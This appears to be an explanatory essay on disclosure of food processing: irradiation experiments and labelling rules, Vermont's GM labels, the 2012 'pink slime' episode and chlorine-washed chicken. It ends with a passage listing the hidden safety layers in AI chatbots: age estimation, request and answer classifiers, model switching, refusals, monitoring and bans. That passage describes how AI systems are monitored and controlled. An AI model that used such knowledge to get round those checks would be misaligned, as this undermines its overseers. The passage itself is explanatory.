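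Rousu and Shogren (2006), in *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, later estimated what these people would have bought in a shop. They assumed that an irradiated sandwich would cost 30 cents more than an ordinary $2 one, and counted anyone who had bid at least 30 cents as a buyer. The table compares their results with Eustice and Bruhn's figures for the share of people who bid anything at all.

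| New text | People | Would pay 30 cents extra, before and after | Bid anything at all, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 39%, then 56% | About 60%, then nearly 90% |
| Unfavourable | 19 | 26%, then 5% | About 60%, then 10–15% |
| Both | 50 | 38%, then 18% | About 60%, then about 40% |

Both sets of figures come from the same experiment. The last column is a better guide to what people like because it includes everyone who preferred the irradiated sandwich, even someone who bid only 10 cents. That person would not have paid 30 cents extra for it, so the column before it is a better guide to what a shop could sell at that price.

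In both columns, the unfavourable text had the stronger effect. Among the 50 people who read both texts, ten stopped buying at the 30-cent premium and nobody started. If people had been equally likely to switch in either direction, all ten would have switched the same way only about once in 500 experiments. Dermot Hayes, who led the research, concluded that "negative information dominates positive".

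The size of each effect is much less certain than its direction. The rise from 39 to 56 per cent after the favourable text came from three people in a group of 18, so the true share who would switch could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 per cent.

The favourable text did have some effect on people who also read the unfavourable one. Rousu and Shogren estimated how strongly people felt about switching by comparing how much they valued the irradiated sandwich with the 30-cent premium. The unfavourable text's average effect across the whole group was 38 cents when people read it alone, but only 12 cents when they read both. So the favourable text didn't win anyone over, but it seems to have made the people who switched away less hostile.

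These estimates in cents are shaky because nobody could bid less than zero. Someone who mildly disliked the irradiated sandwich and someone who was horrified by it would both bid zero, so the difference between them had to be estimated with a statistical model. By that model's estimate, the four people who switched after reading only the unfavourable text would have wanted about $1.50 each to accept an irradiated sandwich, but four low bids are weak evidence for that figure.

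People who worried more about food safety were more likely to reject irradiation after reading the unfavourable text. They may be the customers that sellers of irradiated food hope to attract. People with more education were less likely to change their choice.

The results for pork sandwiches may not apply to other foods. In the earlier auctions, the researchers put the chance of catching the worm from an ordinary sandwich at about 1 in 2.6 million, so irradiation offered very little extra safety. A parent deciding whether to buy irradiated hamburgers during an *E. coli* outbreak might be harder to scare off.

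### Can a rebuttal restore confidence?

Eustice and Bruhn describe another experiment, in which researchers tried to answer the opponents directly. The researchers gave 96 people a Department of Agriculture brochure about irradiation and asked them to choose between irradiated and ordinary chicken breasts. The participants then had to buy what they had chosen, and 79 per cent bought irradiated chicken.

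Next, the participants read the same unfavourable text as in Ames. When the researchers asked what they would choose if they could decide again, only 43 per cent picked irradiated chicken. Finally, the participants watched a television report in which the journalist John Stossel examined the protests in Florida and sided with irradiation. The researchers added seven points, including that irradiated food is not radioactive and that no study had linked it to cancer or birth defects. After this, 82 per cent said they would choose irradiated chicken.

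Only the first choice was binding. The 43 and 82 per cent figures come from answers to a hypothetical question, and people who had just watched a researcher argue for irradiation may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

The order of the messages also favoured irradiation. Its supporters spoke first and last, and their reply included a television programme, while the opponents, Food & Water, had a single text and no chance to respond. If they had been able to reply, the share might well have fallen again.

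In the Ames experiment, the favourable text mostly praised irradiation and did not answer the cancer claim, whereas in the chicken experiment the researchers answered the opponents' claims one by one. A specific answer may work better than general reassurance, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. To find out, researchers would need to vary the order and the type of reply separately, and make people pay for their final choice as well as their first.

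A rebuttal also has to be accurate. One of the researchers' points was that grilling and frying produce compounds similar to those in irradiated food. This is true of most compounds in irradiated food, but apparently not of 2-alkylcyclobutanones, the ones in the rat tumour study. An opponent who knew this could have used it to cast doubt on the other six points.

### Why did willingness produce so few sales?

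At first, hardly anyone could buy irradiated meat. In the late 1990s, half of Americans told FoodNet they would buy it, but according to USDA, only four shops in the country routinely sold irradiated food.

In the summer of 2001, Gaynor, Jensen and Jaenicke interviewed 40 managers of supermarket meat departments around Knoxville, Tennessee, for *Meat Managers' Expectations Regarding Marketing of Irradiated Red Meats*. None of the managers sold irradiated meat, and 38 said their companies had told them nothing about irradiated red meat. They doubted that customers would pay much more for it. But those who expected to stock it eventually thought that, on average, it would make up about 27 per cent of their red meat sales within five years. This was far too optimistic, as irradiated beef still had less than 0.1 per cent of the US market ten years later.

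Irradiated beef later sold poorly in thousands of supermarkets, so lack of supply can't be the whole explanation. Many people who say they would buy irradiated food probably mean only that they wouldn't mind it, and they will take the ordinary pack if it is cheaper or looks fresher.

Irradiated beef can have a small market share even when many shoppers say they would pay extra for it. Suppose a quarter of shoppers would do so, as in the FoodNet survey, but only one shop in five stocks it. If the willing shoppers in those shops choose it one time in four, it will take 1.25 per cent of the market. That is far below what the survey seems to suggest, but more than ten times the share that irradiated beef actually had. Some of the people who said they would pay extra must have changed their minds at the meat counter, or never noticed that they had a choice.

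## Does a label help or hurt?

Companies that sell irradiated food have long blamed poor sales on the required irradiation label, which they say shoppers read as a warning. Consumer groups reply that people can't decide for themselves unless they're told how their food was treated. The argument began before American shops sold much irradiated food. Since then Congress and the FDA have considered weakening the labeling rule several times, but it has hardly changed.

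### Why did the FDA require a label?

The FDA's original proposal, in February 1984, would have allowed several foods to be irradiated without a label telling shoppers. Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, admitted to "some concern about the public acceptance" of irradiated food but thought education would solve the problem, according to Cooperative Grocer's *Hold the Cesium, Please! (It Won't be on the Label)*.

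The FDA received more than 5,000 comments, many asking for retail labels, and changed its position. From April 1986, it required retail packages to carry the Radura symbol and the words "Treated with radiation" or "Treated by irradiation".

The FDA based the label on misbranding law, under which a label can mislead by leaving out a "material" fact. It stressed that the label had nothing to do with safety. Shoppers can see that food has been canned or frozen, but irradiated strawberries look fresh. Without a statement, the agency argued, people would assume they were unprocessed. Irradiation can also change a food's taste or texture in ways that buyers can't see in the shop.

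Opponents of the label pointed out that bakers don't have to disclose that their wheat was fumigated. The FDA answered that such treatments don't ordinarily change the characteristics of the food, and that Congress had specifically exempted pesticides. It added that a fact could be material because consumers thought it was important, and it took the large number of letters as evidence that they did.

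Under this last argument, oddly, a good letter-writing campaign can make a fact material. The FDA also applied the argument inconsistently. In 1992 it rejected a label for all genetically modified food (Noah, 2020), although shoppers can't see genetic modification any more than they can see irradiation.

### Why has nobody found a friendlier word?

The word "radiation" was the main problem for companies. A commenter on the 1984 proposal suggested "picowave treatment", to sound like "microwave". The FDA rejected the term because neither scientists nor food companies used it, so shoppers would learn no more from it than from "radiation". People also associate microwaves with cooking, and irradiation doesn't cook food. The FDA turned down "ionizing energy" partly because people might think it referred to calories. The Environmental Protection Agency objected to the Radura symbol because it thought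 the symbol looked too much like its own logo.

The FDA planned to stop requiring the words in April 1988 and keep only the Radura, which it hoped shoppers would recognise by then. But few foods carried the symbol, so people had little chance to learn it. The FDA extended the requirement for the words and made it permanent in 1990, according to its notice in the Federal Register (1999).

In 1997 Congress decided that the irradiation statement on food labels need not be more prominent than the list of ingredients. The legislators who negotiated the law also said that the statement should not read as a warning or cause "inappropriate consumer anxiety". Senator Tom Harkin told the FDA that the existing label could "foster baseless fears", and suggested the terms "cold pasteurization" or "electronic pasteurization". The National Food Processors Association asked the agency to drop the label altogether.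 The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, wanted a stronger label that also covered irradiated ingredients.

When the FDA asked for public comments in 1999, most of the roughly 5,550 it received favoured keeping the label. The next year, after hundreds of letters and calls, Congress postponed a plan to weaken the label, according to Public Citizen's *Irradiated Food Labeling Law Wins Reprieve* (2000).

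The FDA then held focus groups in Maryland, Minnesota and California in the summer of 2001. The FDA's *Irradiation in the Production, Processing and Handling of Food* (2007) reports that most participants found "cold pasteurization" and "electronic pasteurization" misleading, because the terms seemed to hide something. They did not see the existing label as a warning, though most were unsure whether irradiated food was safe. This is evidence against the companies' view, but it isn't strong, because people who spend an hour discussing a label may react differently from shoppers who glance at it.

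A 2002 farm law passed by Congress lets a company call irradiated food "pasteurized" if it shows that its process destroys the most resistant dangerous microbes likely to be in the food and protects people at least as well as an approved form of pasteurisation. The protection must last for the food's shelf life. The company sends its evidence to the FDA, which has 120 days to object.

A shopper who cares only about bacteria could reasonably treat food that meets this standard as pasteurised, but the word would mislead shoppers who want to avoid irradiation, and they have the most use for a label. According to ProFood World, some companies also found the new term hard to accept, including the supermarket chain Wegmans, which already sold irradiated food.

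The 2002 law also let companies petition the FDA for other wording while the agency revised the rule, but by April 2007 none had. The FDA wanted petitioners to submit all their evidence, favourable and unfavourable, including research on how shoppers understood the new words. After the focus groups, companies may not have expected that research to help them.

### What became of the 2007 proposal?

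In April 2007 the FDA proposed to require a label only where irradiation had caused a "material change". It defined this as a change in a food's taste, smell, texture, nutrition or use that shoppers couldn't detect before buying.

The agency gave bananas and spices as examples. Irradiated bananas would need a label because they ripen slowly, and someone who bought them for banana bread might find them still too firm when it was time to bake. Irradiated spices may keep longer, but they would not need a label because cooks use them in the same way as other spices. Killing bacteria would not count as a material change by itself, because people already expect food to be safe.

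In 1986 the FDA had thought people needed to know that a food had been irradiated. Now it thought they needed to know only how irradiation had changed the food, which was closer to its policy on genetically modified food. But irradiation affects foods differently. The FDA cited research in which a dose of 0.5 kGy made diced Roma tomatoes 30 per cent less firm, while 1 kGy had no such effect on celery. Manufacturers would have had to test each product and decide for themselves whether it had changed enough to need a label.

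The proposal would also have made irradiated food harder to find for people who wanted it. A cancer patient with a weak immune system might look for food irradiated to kill bacteria, but companies could have left the treatment off the label.

The Center for Food Safety's *Labeling of Irradiated Foods* calls the FDA's plan an attempt to "appease industry at the expense of the public". The FDA said it was responding to the 2002 law and thought that labelling all irradiated food might no longer be necessary. It did not claim that shoppers or markets needed the change.

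By December 2009 the FDA had summarised more than 32,000 comments. Officials told the GAO that they were working on a final rule but didn't know when they would finish it, and apparently they never did. The FDA's industry guide, *Understanding Food Irradiation*, still says irradiated food must carry both the Radura and the written statement. In 2026 the FDA website still had its 2002 guidance on the petition procedure, which was meant to last only until a final rule replaced it.

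Australia and New Zealand, which share a food regulator, also considered dropping their compulsory label. Opponents of the change included Consumer NZ, Friends of the Earth and New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, according to The Canberra Times' *Irradiation food labelling review draws mixed response*. *Labelling Review*, by the anti-irradiation group Food Irradiation Watch, reports that most submissions opposed the change and that the label stayed.

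These consultations don't measure what most shoppers think, because people who write to a regulator care far more than average. But they help explain why labels remain. Removing a label takes information away from people who already use it, while the shoppers who might benefit from more irradiated food have little reason to write in.

### What do spices show?

Spices offer the best real-world comparison, because irradiated pepper needs a label when it is sold in a jar but not when it is an ingredient in soup. The FDA reasoned that people can already see that soup is processed.

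A spice industry representative told the GAO that companies use steam for spices sold in jars to avoid the label, even though irradiation removes bacteria more effectively. The label therefore affects what companies do, but this doesn't show that shoppers would have refused irradiated pepper, since the companies never offered it to them.

Irradiation was most common where labels didn't have to mention it. In 2000 the GAO estimated that 97 million pounds of food were irradiated each year, of which 95 million pounds were spices and other dried seasonings. The FDA used this estimate in its proposal. Irradiated products made up 9.5 per cent of the spices Americans consumed, compared with 0.005 per cent of the fruit and vegetables. Labelling can't explain the whole gap, because spices are also cheaper to ship and easier to store than fresh produce.

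A jar of pepper treated with ethylene oxide, the probable carcinogen that irradiation has often replaced, needs no label like the one required on irradiated food. A company that wants to avoid alarming its customers therefore has a reason to choose the gas over irradiation. Industry representatives told the GAO that retail spices would probably switch to irradiation fastest if the label were no longer required, because spice producers wanted to move away from gas.

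The European Union's stricter 1999 directive on irradiation requires labels to identify irradiated ingredients as well as whole foods, even if the ingredients are present only in small amounts, so a European soup company would have to declare its irradiated pepper.

European companies irradiate far less food in total than American companies irradiate in spices alone. The EU has also banned ethylene oxide for treating food, which should have made irradiation more attractive there. We would expect this difference if having to label irradiated ingredients discouraged companies, but Europe also has tighter limits on which foods they may irradiate.

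One reasonable argument against labelling every irradiated ingredient is that it would dilute the label's meaning. The Alaska Department of Health and Social Services argued this about foods with minute quantities of irradiated spice in the 1980s, when the state legislature was considering the question. If a pinch of irradiated pepper is enough to require the label, shoppers can't tell whether the rest of the meal was irradiated. But a person who objects to irradiation on principle may care about the pinch of pepper too. American regulators still differ on the question. The Department of Agriculture, unlike the FDA, generally requires products to disclose irradiated ingredients.

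### Can better wording repair the label?

Tatum (2019), in *The Effect of Labeling on Mitigating Cognitive Biases about Food Irradiation*, tested this with more than 550 people recruited online. Each saw a picture of bananas with one of 11 versions of the label. They rated their attitude to eating the bananas, how safe the bananas seemed and how likely they were to buy them. The table shows seven of the versions, and higher scores are more favorable.

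| Label on the bananas | Attitude (out of 9) | Perceived safety (out of 9) | Likely to buy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Radura only | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Radura and "Treated with irradiation" | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Message about staying healthy | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Message about avoiding illness | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Message that Americans have eaten irradiated food for over 40 years | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
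| Message about killing parasites and insects | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Bananas with no label scored best on all three measures. The standard label significantly worsened people's attitudes and sense of safety. Of the messages meant to offset this effect, the one about staying healthy did best, but none was significantly better than the standard label. The message about parasites was meant to be the most persuasive, but it did not help, possibly because people had not been thinking about parasites and disliked the reminder.

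The Radura seemed to do less harm alone than with the words, probably because many people didn't know what it meant. The FDA's original plan for a symbol-only label might therefore have helped sales, but partly by leaving shoppers uninformed.

The evidence on buying is weaker, partly because participants didn't have to spend any money. Tatum concludes that the standard label made people less likely to buy the bananas, but the overall differences in buying intention between the labels could easily have arisen by chance.

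Bananas were also a hard test for messages about food poisoning, because people peel them and rarely think of them as dangerous. A similar message might work better on ground beef, where the CDC's survey linked worry about germs to interest in irradiation.

### Did labels calm fears about genetically modified food?

The most surprising evidence in favour of labels comes from Vermont. In July 2016 it became the only US state where a law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect. The labels said "produced with genetic engineering" or similar, with no warning or explanation. A federal law overrode Vermont's later that month, but the labels stayed on many packages for longer.

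*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. It reported that the labels reduced opposition to genetically engineered food by 19 per cent. In a blog post, *GMO labels*, Jayson Lusk recalls that he had expected compulsory labels to make people more worried by suggesting that something was unsafe.

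The average scores from each survey, on a scale from 1 to 5, give a less dramatic picture:

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after the labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after the labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont was 0.24 points lower in the surveys after the labels than in those before, while concern elsewhere rose by 0.04. The difference is 0.28 points, or about 7 per cent of Vermont's earlier average. The 19 per cent figure comes from a statistical model that gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so that figure in effect rests on the assumption that it would have kept rising without them.

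That assumption is doubtful. Vermont's score hardly changed between March 2014 and March 2017. Most of the apparent benefit comes from an unusually high score shortly before the labels and an unusually low one shortly after. Opposition may have peaked in March 2016 because the law was in the news, and then returned to normal.

The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that such food was a health hazard. This difference matters less because the study compares changes over time, but an event could still affect opposition and worry differently.

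The safest conclusion is that simple labels did not frighten Vermonters, although many opponents of labelling had predicted they would. It is much less certain that the labels reassured anyone. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but their surveys couldn't test this.

Grocery sales data also suggest this. Aaron Adalja and colleagues (2023) found that Vermont's compulsory labels for genetically modified food had no clear effect of their own on demand. The public debate about labelling had already increased demand for products sold as free of genetic modification. People who cared about the issue had apparently changed what they bought before the labels appeared.

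The federal law that replaced Vermont's uses the word "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew. Since January 2022 food companies have had to disclose bioengineered ingredients, but instead of words they may use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. A code is unlikely to alarm shoppers who never scan it, but it can't give them much sense of control either.

### When is a label likely to put people off?

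Supporters of labels are right that people can't act on a preference for less processed food unless someone tells them about the processing. Failing to disclose the process could also confirm the suspicion that companies have something to hide, as the FDA's focus groups showed.

Companies are right that a true statement can still mislead. Sellers must label irradiated chicken, but they don't have to say how often the untreated chicken beside it carries *Salmonella*. A shopper who sees radiation mentioned on only one package may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the irradiated chicken is riskier.

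A label is most likely to reduce sales when the product is sold beside an unlabeled one that is cheaper or equally good. It matters less when shoppers want the product for some other reason, as with the irradiated mangoes that sold out in Florida. Companies can make the effect larger than shoppers alone would, because they may switch to steam or gas to avoid the label before finding out whether shoppers mind it.

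Familiarity probably matters too. Genetically modified maize and soya were already in many ordinary American foods, so Vermonters would have seen the new labels on things they had eaten for years. Irradiation labels are so rare that a shopper may wonder what was wrong with the pack. Selling more labelled irradiated food might reduce that suspicion, but companies are reluctant to sell it until shoppers are less wary.

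Labeling the alternatives as well would make the comparison fairer. If the label on every jar of pepper listed whether the company had used steam, ethylene oxide or irradiation, shoppers would know more and irradiation would no longer stand out. Spice companies might still prefer steam, but they could no longer avoid a label by choosing ethylene oxide.

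## What happens when an undisclosed process comes to light?

In early 2012, most of the ground beef in American supermarkets contained an ingredient few shoppers had heard of, which the meat industry called lean finely textured beef. On 7 March, an ABC News television report called it "pink slime". Within three weeks, most big grocery chains had dropped it, and its main manufacturer had stopped work at three of its four plants.

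### How did the process work?

Cutting a carcass into steaks and roasts leaves trimmings that are about half fat. In 1991 Beef Products, Inc. (BPI), a South Dakota company, developed a way to recover the meat by warming the trimmings to about 40 °C and spinning them in a centrifuge to separate the fat. The remaining meat was about 95 per cent lean. Other companies mixed it into their ground beef, where it usually made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

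BPI's product appealed to processors because it lowered their costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Lean Finely Textured Beef* (2012) gives an example from the economist Derrell Peel. To make 100 pounds of ground beef that is 86 per cent lean, a processor normally needs 90 pounds of expensive lean trimmings. With 10 pounds of BPI's product, it needs only about 79 pounds of those trimmings.

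Trimmings are easily contaminated, and warming them helps bacteria grow. BPI therefore exposed the meat to ammonia gas, which dissolved in its moisture to form ammonium hydroxide. This made the meat more alkaline and killed *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. BPI then froze the meat quickly and pressed it.

### Why did no label mention it?

Companies didn't tell shoppers about the recovered meat or the ammonia, and regulators didn't require them to. Regulators regarded the recovered meat as beef, so from 1994 companies could add it to ground beef without listing it. The Department of Agriculture approved the ammonia treatment in 2001 and classed ammonia as a "processing aid", which companies can leave off ingredient lists if, for example, only insignificant amounts remain and they have no effect on the finished food. The FDA had long considered ammonium hydroxide safe, and companies also use it in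 cheese, chocolate and baked goods.

Each of these reasons is defensible, but the result was odd. Irradiated ground beef had to carry a label, while beef containing ammonia-treated trimmings did not, even though shoppers couldn't detect either treatment.

Some of the department's staff objected. In 2002 Gerald Zirnstein, a government microbiologist, called the product "pink slime" in an internal email. He considered its use in ground beef "a form of fraudulent labeling", according to The Counter, a food news website. The New York Times published his remarks in December 2009. In 2011 the chef Jamie Oliver attacked the product on television, using what looked like household ammonia to imitate the process. McDonald's, Burger King and Taco Bell stopped using it that year, though McDonald's denied that any particular event was the reason. The process was public knowledge well before March 2012,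 but people had to follow the news to learn about it.

### How quickly did companies drop it?

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The Daily, an online newspaper, reports that the government is buying 7 million pounds of the product for school lunches |
| 7 March | ABC News broadcasts its report |
| 15 March | The Department of Agriculture says schools may choose beef without it |
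| 21–23 March | Safeway, Kroger and most other large grocery chains say they will stop selling it |
| 26 March | BPI suspends work at three plants |
| 28 March | Cargill, which makes a similar product, says it is cutting production |
| 2 April | AFA Foods, a ground beef processor, files for bankruptcy |

The grocers that dropped the product said it was safe but that their customers didn't want it. Parents had also complained to schools, and an online petition collected a quarter of a million signatures, according to Food Safety News' *Nearly every state opts out of pink slime for school lunch* (2012). Only Iowa, Nebraska and South Dakota, where BPI had operations, ordered school beef that might contain it for the following year. The other states agreed to pay 3 per cent more to avoid it, according to Shah's *Few States Choose Beef With 'Pink Slime' For School Lunches* (2012).

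Most of the grocers acted before news coverage peaked. McKendree, Widmar and Widmar (2014), in *Quantifying Consumers' Perceptions of Lean Finely Textured Beef*, counted more than 425 stories in the week of 25 to 31 March, just after the big chains made their announcements. Some of that coverage was probably about the announcements.

BPI said its revenue fell by 80 per cent, to $130 million, and it laid off about 700 of its 1,300 workers. In September 2012 it sued ABC for defamation, seeking up to $1.9 billion in damages. A South Dakota law against disparaging food products could have tripled that amount. ABC replied that it had never called the product unsafe and had reported only that labels didn't mention it.

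The trial began in June 2017, and the two sides settled after three and a half weeks. ABC did not retract its reports or apologise, according to Fortune's *ABC Settles ‘Pink Slime’ Defamation Lawsuit* (2017). The terms were confidential, but CBS News' *Disney "pink slime" lawsuit settled for whopping $177 million* found a clue to the amount in the accounts of ABC's owner, The Walt Disney Company (2017), which had recorded a $177 million charge for settling litigation. That figure allowed for insurance, so the full payment may have been larger. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the reports were misleading.

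### Did shoppers stop buying ground beef?

Shoppers reacted much less than grocers did. Ground beef sales fell 11 per cent in March, according to The National Provisioner's *Ground beef sales down 11% in March* (2012). But the market research firm Nielsen found that the volume of ground beef sold over the year to 25 August fell only 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for beef as a whole (Agri Marketing's *Report Shows Beef Sales Unaffected by LFTB Controversy*). Both figures can be right, because an 11 per cent fall in one month takes less than 1 per cent off a year's sales.

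*Does media influence consumer demand?* (Yadavalli and Jones, 2014), the main study of demand, compared weekly meat sales with the amount of news coverage. It found no significant immediate change in demand for ground beef or other meats. Purchases of pork, turkey and the most expensive grade of beef changed two or more weeks later, but only temporarily. However, the same researchers' summary for the Department of Agriculture, *Effect of Media on Consumer Demand for Lean Finely Textured Beef Muted* (Jones and Yadavalli, 2014), describes a temporary effect on ground beef that lasted several months.

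We can't tell from these figures whether shoppers would have accepted the product, because grocers withdrew it. By March 2013 only about 5 per cent of ground beef reportedly contained it. Someone who bought hamburger that spring might not have minded the product, might have trusted the shop to remove it, or might never have heard of it.

McKendree and her colleagues asked more directly in an online survey of 798 Americans in June 2012. About 80 per cent had bought ground beef in the previous six months, but only 11 per cent thought they had bought lean finely textured beef. Given how common it had been, many of the others had probably bought it without knowing. 87 per cent said they would not buy lean finely textured beef in the next six months.

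That figure probably exaggerates the opposition, because the question called the product "pink slime" before giving its official name. People who had never heard of "pink slime" were about as likely to refuse it as people who had, so the name alone may have been enough to put people off. In a later random-sample survey, the term "pink slime" was strongly linked to a belief that ground beef was risky.

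The product's taste was not the problem. In *Preference evaluation of ground beef*, Depue, Neilson and colleagues (2018) report a double-blind test at a Midwestern university in which 222 people tasted beef with and without the product. Participants liked the samples equally overall, and found beef containing 15 per cent of the product slightly juicier and more tender.

### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

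Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experiment could tell some people about the process through an ordinary label and others through a critical news report, then compare what each group would buy. The evidence we have comes from companies that added labels after the scandal.

Hy-Vee, a Midwestern grocery chain, dropped the product, then decided within days to sell ground beef both with and without it, with each kind labelled. One of its meat supervisors later said that once customers learned it was safe and was beef, "it became a non-issue". Sales of the beef containing it rose a little as beef prices increased. This suggests that some people will buy the product knowingly, at least when it is cheaper. But this is one company's account, and customers who strongly objected could have bought the other kind or shopped elsewhere.

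Cargill surveyed 3,000 people who bought ground beef and concluded that they wanted finely textured beef to be labeled but had no objection to it once they understood what it was. In November 2013 it promised to print "Contains Finely Textured Beef" on its own brand (Cargill, 2013). The label would reach few shoppers, though, because Cargill sold most of its ground beef to other companies, which decided what to print on their packs (Star Tribune's *Cargill says it will identify 'finely textured beef' with labels*).

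In McKendree's survey, 61 per cent of people who thought they had recently bought the product would buy it again, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. Anyone who knew about it and disliked it had probably stopped buying it. That alone could produce the gap, so the survey doesn't show that people accept what they already know they are eating.

Late disclosure also hurt shops that had done nothing wrong. MPR News' *'Pink slime' is making a comeback* (2014) quotes an Iowa man who had stopped buying hamburger at his local Fareway because he found the practice "deceptive". Fareway had never sold beef containing the product, but without labels he had no easy way to know that.

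### How did it come back?

Rising beef prices brought the product back. Ground beef went from about $2.25 a pound in 2010 to nearly $4 in 2014. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Is finely textured beef staging a comeback?* (2014), Cargill's volume had recovered to about 60 per cent of its earlier level by September 2014, and it had more customers than before, though many were small. Kroger and Supervalu still refused to stock it. Much of the recovery was probably in unlabelled beef and processed foods such as lasagne, so it isn't good evidence that informed shoppers had changed their minds.

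In late 2018 the Department of Agriculture decided that BPI's newer product met the legal definition of ground beef, so BPI could sell it to shoppers under that name, with nothing to distinguish it from ordinary hamburger. The company told Drovers (*Beef Products Inc. Works to Shake Off 'Pink Slime' Label*) that the decision recognised improvements in its process and did not reclassify the old product. When The Counter asked what had changed, BPI mentioned a switch to boneless trimmings but gave few other details.

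Even some people in the meat trade thought the new name was a mistake. "It blew up on us once before," one wrote on an industry website, predicting that it would again. The scandal had led to some voluntary labels, but the official response six years later allowed BPI to disclose less.

### Why do Europeans object to chlorine-washed chicken?

American poultry plants can rinse or chill carcasses in water containing a disinfectant, to kill *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* on the skin. The wash removes many of the bacteria but not all, partly because some shelter in skin folds and feather follicles. The industry says most plants now use peracetic acid instead of chlorine, so the popular name "chlorinated chicken" is out of date. As with BPI's ammonia, US rules generally treat these washes as processing aids, and the packaging doesn't mention them.

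Since 1997 the European Union has allowed only water for removing surface contamination from poultry unless regulators approve something else, and Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. The main objection to chemical washes is not that their residues are poisonous. In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority found no safety concern with four disinfectants at the proposed doses. The European Commission proposed allowing them in 2008, but member governments refused. The EU has since approved lactic acid for washing beef carcasses.

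European officials mainly argue that washing poultry carcasses at the end can hide poor hygiene earlier on. EU countries must meet targets for reducing *Salmonella* in live flocks, whereas the US Department of Agriculture has no authority over hygiene on farms. The department also usually tests carcasses after the wash, so a good result can't show whether the birds arrived clean. Critics made the same complaint about pasteurised milk.

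The suspicion is reasonable, but the European approach has not produced clean chicken either. In 2014 and 2015, Britain's Food Standards Agency found *Campylobacter* on 73 per cent of fresh shop-bought chickens. Supporters of washing can fairly ask why a country shouldn't have both strict farms and a final wash. One reply is that washing may make tests less reliable. In 2018, researchers at the University of Southampton found that some chlorine-treated bacteria on spinach no longer grew in standard laboratory tests but could still infect worms. The same may not happen on chicken at the doses plants use, but it is worth checking.

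The United States has pressed for years to sell washed chicken in Europe. Britain and the United States announced a trade deal in May 2025 in which each agreed to take more of the other's beef, but Britain kept its ban on washed chicken. The EU also kept its ban in its deal with Washington that summer, and both bans were still in place at the start of 2026. Britain has another reason to keep its ban, because in May 2025 it agreed to work towards a food trade agreement with the EU that would tie it to EU food safety rules.

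### Can we tell the complaints apart?

People who objected to these products may have disliked the process, resented the secrecy or suspected that the treatment covered up carelessness. The ABC report encouraged all three reactions. It described beef containing scraps that were once used in dog food and were "sprayed with ammonia to make them safe to eat", none of which was mentioned on the label.

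Cargill's product used citric acid instead of ammonia, but still lost about 80 per cent of its volume by the end of March 2012. The Western Producer's *Cargill to change beef labelling over ‘pink slime’* says the citric acid spared Cargill some of the anger on social media. Ammonia therefore can't have been the whole problem. People may still have been disgusted by the trimmings and the centrifuge used to make both products, or may not have known that there were two products.

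Chlorine in Britain is a similar case. The British drink chlorinated tap water, and salad companies often wash bagged leaves in chlorinated water without much protest. A general fear of chlorine is therefore unlikely to explain the hostility to chlorine-washed chicken, though many shoppers probably don't know that salad is washed this way.

Hy-Vee's labels come closest to testing whether customers resented the secrecy, because they disclosed the product without changing it. Sales records would be much better evidence than a supervisor's recollection, especially if some shops had labelled the beef and others had sold the same beef at the same price without a label.

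To learn whether a treatment encourages carelessness, which labels and surveys can't show, inspectors would need to measure contamination before the treatment step. They would need to compare plants that use the treatment with plants that don't, and check whether contamination rises after a plant adopts it.

There was some reason to worry about BPI. In 2009 the New York Times reporter Michael Moss revealed that the Department of Agriculture had trusted the ammonia treatment so much that in 2007 it exempted the company from routine testing of hamburger meat. Separate tests for the school lunch programme had found *Salmonella* in BPI's meat at a rate of 36 per 1,000 samples, compared with nine for other suppliers. Trimmings are a riskier raw material, so the higher rate doesn't prove that BPI was careless.

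BPI later tested every batch and released it only after a negative result. Nancy Donley, who led a group for victims of food poisoning, visited its plant and defended the company in 2012. By then BPI could answer the charge of carelessness better than most of its critics realised, but shoppers could not see the test results on a pack of hamburger.

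## What unseen safety layers do AI products have, and how have people responded?

A message to a chatbot can pass through half a dozen safety layers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both describe theirs in public documents. The details differ between the companies and change often, but the layers act in roughly this order:

| Layer | When it acts | What the user sees |
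|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | Before the message, based on the account | An email and a prompt, if the account moves to a teen version |
| Safety classifier on the request | Before the model answers | Nothing, unless it flags the request |
| Switch to another model | After a flag | A notice in Claude, sometimes a note in ChatGPT |
| Trained refusal | While the model writes | A refusal or a partial answer |
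| Safety classifier on the answer | During or after writing | An answer that stops or never appears |
| Conversation monitoring | During and after the conversation | Usually nothing |
| Ban or police report | After human review | A closed account or, rarely, a visit from the police |

ChatGPT estimates whether each user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says the estimate combines behavioural and account-level signals, such as how long the account has existed and when its owner is usually active. If the estimate changes, an adult's account may move to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says adults can return to the adult version by verifying their age. Doing so means giving OpenAI or its contractor more personal information.

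Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes a safety classifier for Claude Fable, its most capable public model. Staff write rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones, use the rules to prepare training data, and train the classifier on it. Classifiers check every request to Fable and everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results. Something the user didn't type can therefore cause a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns.

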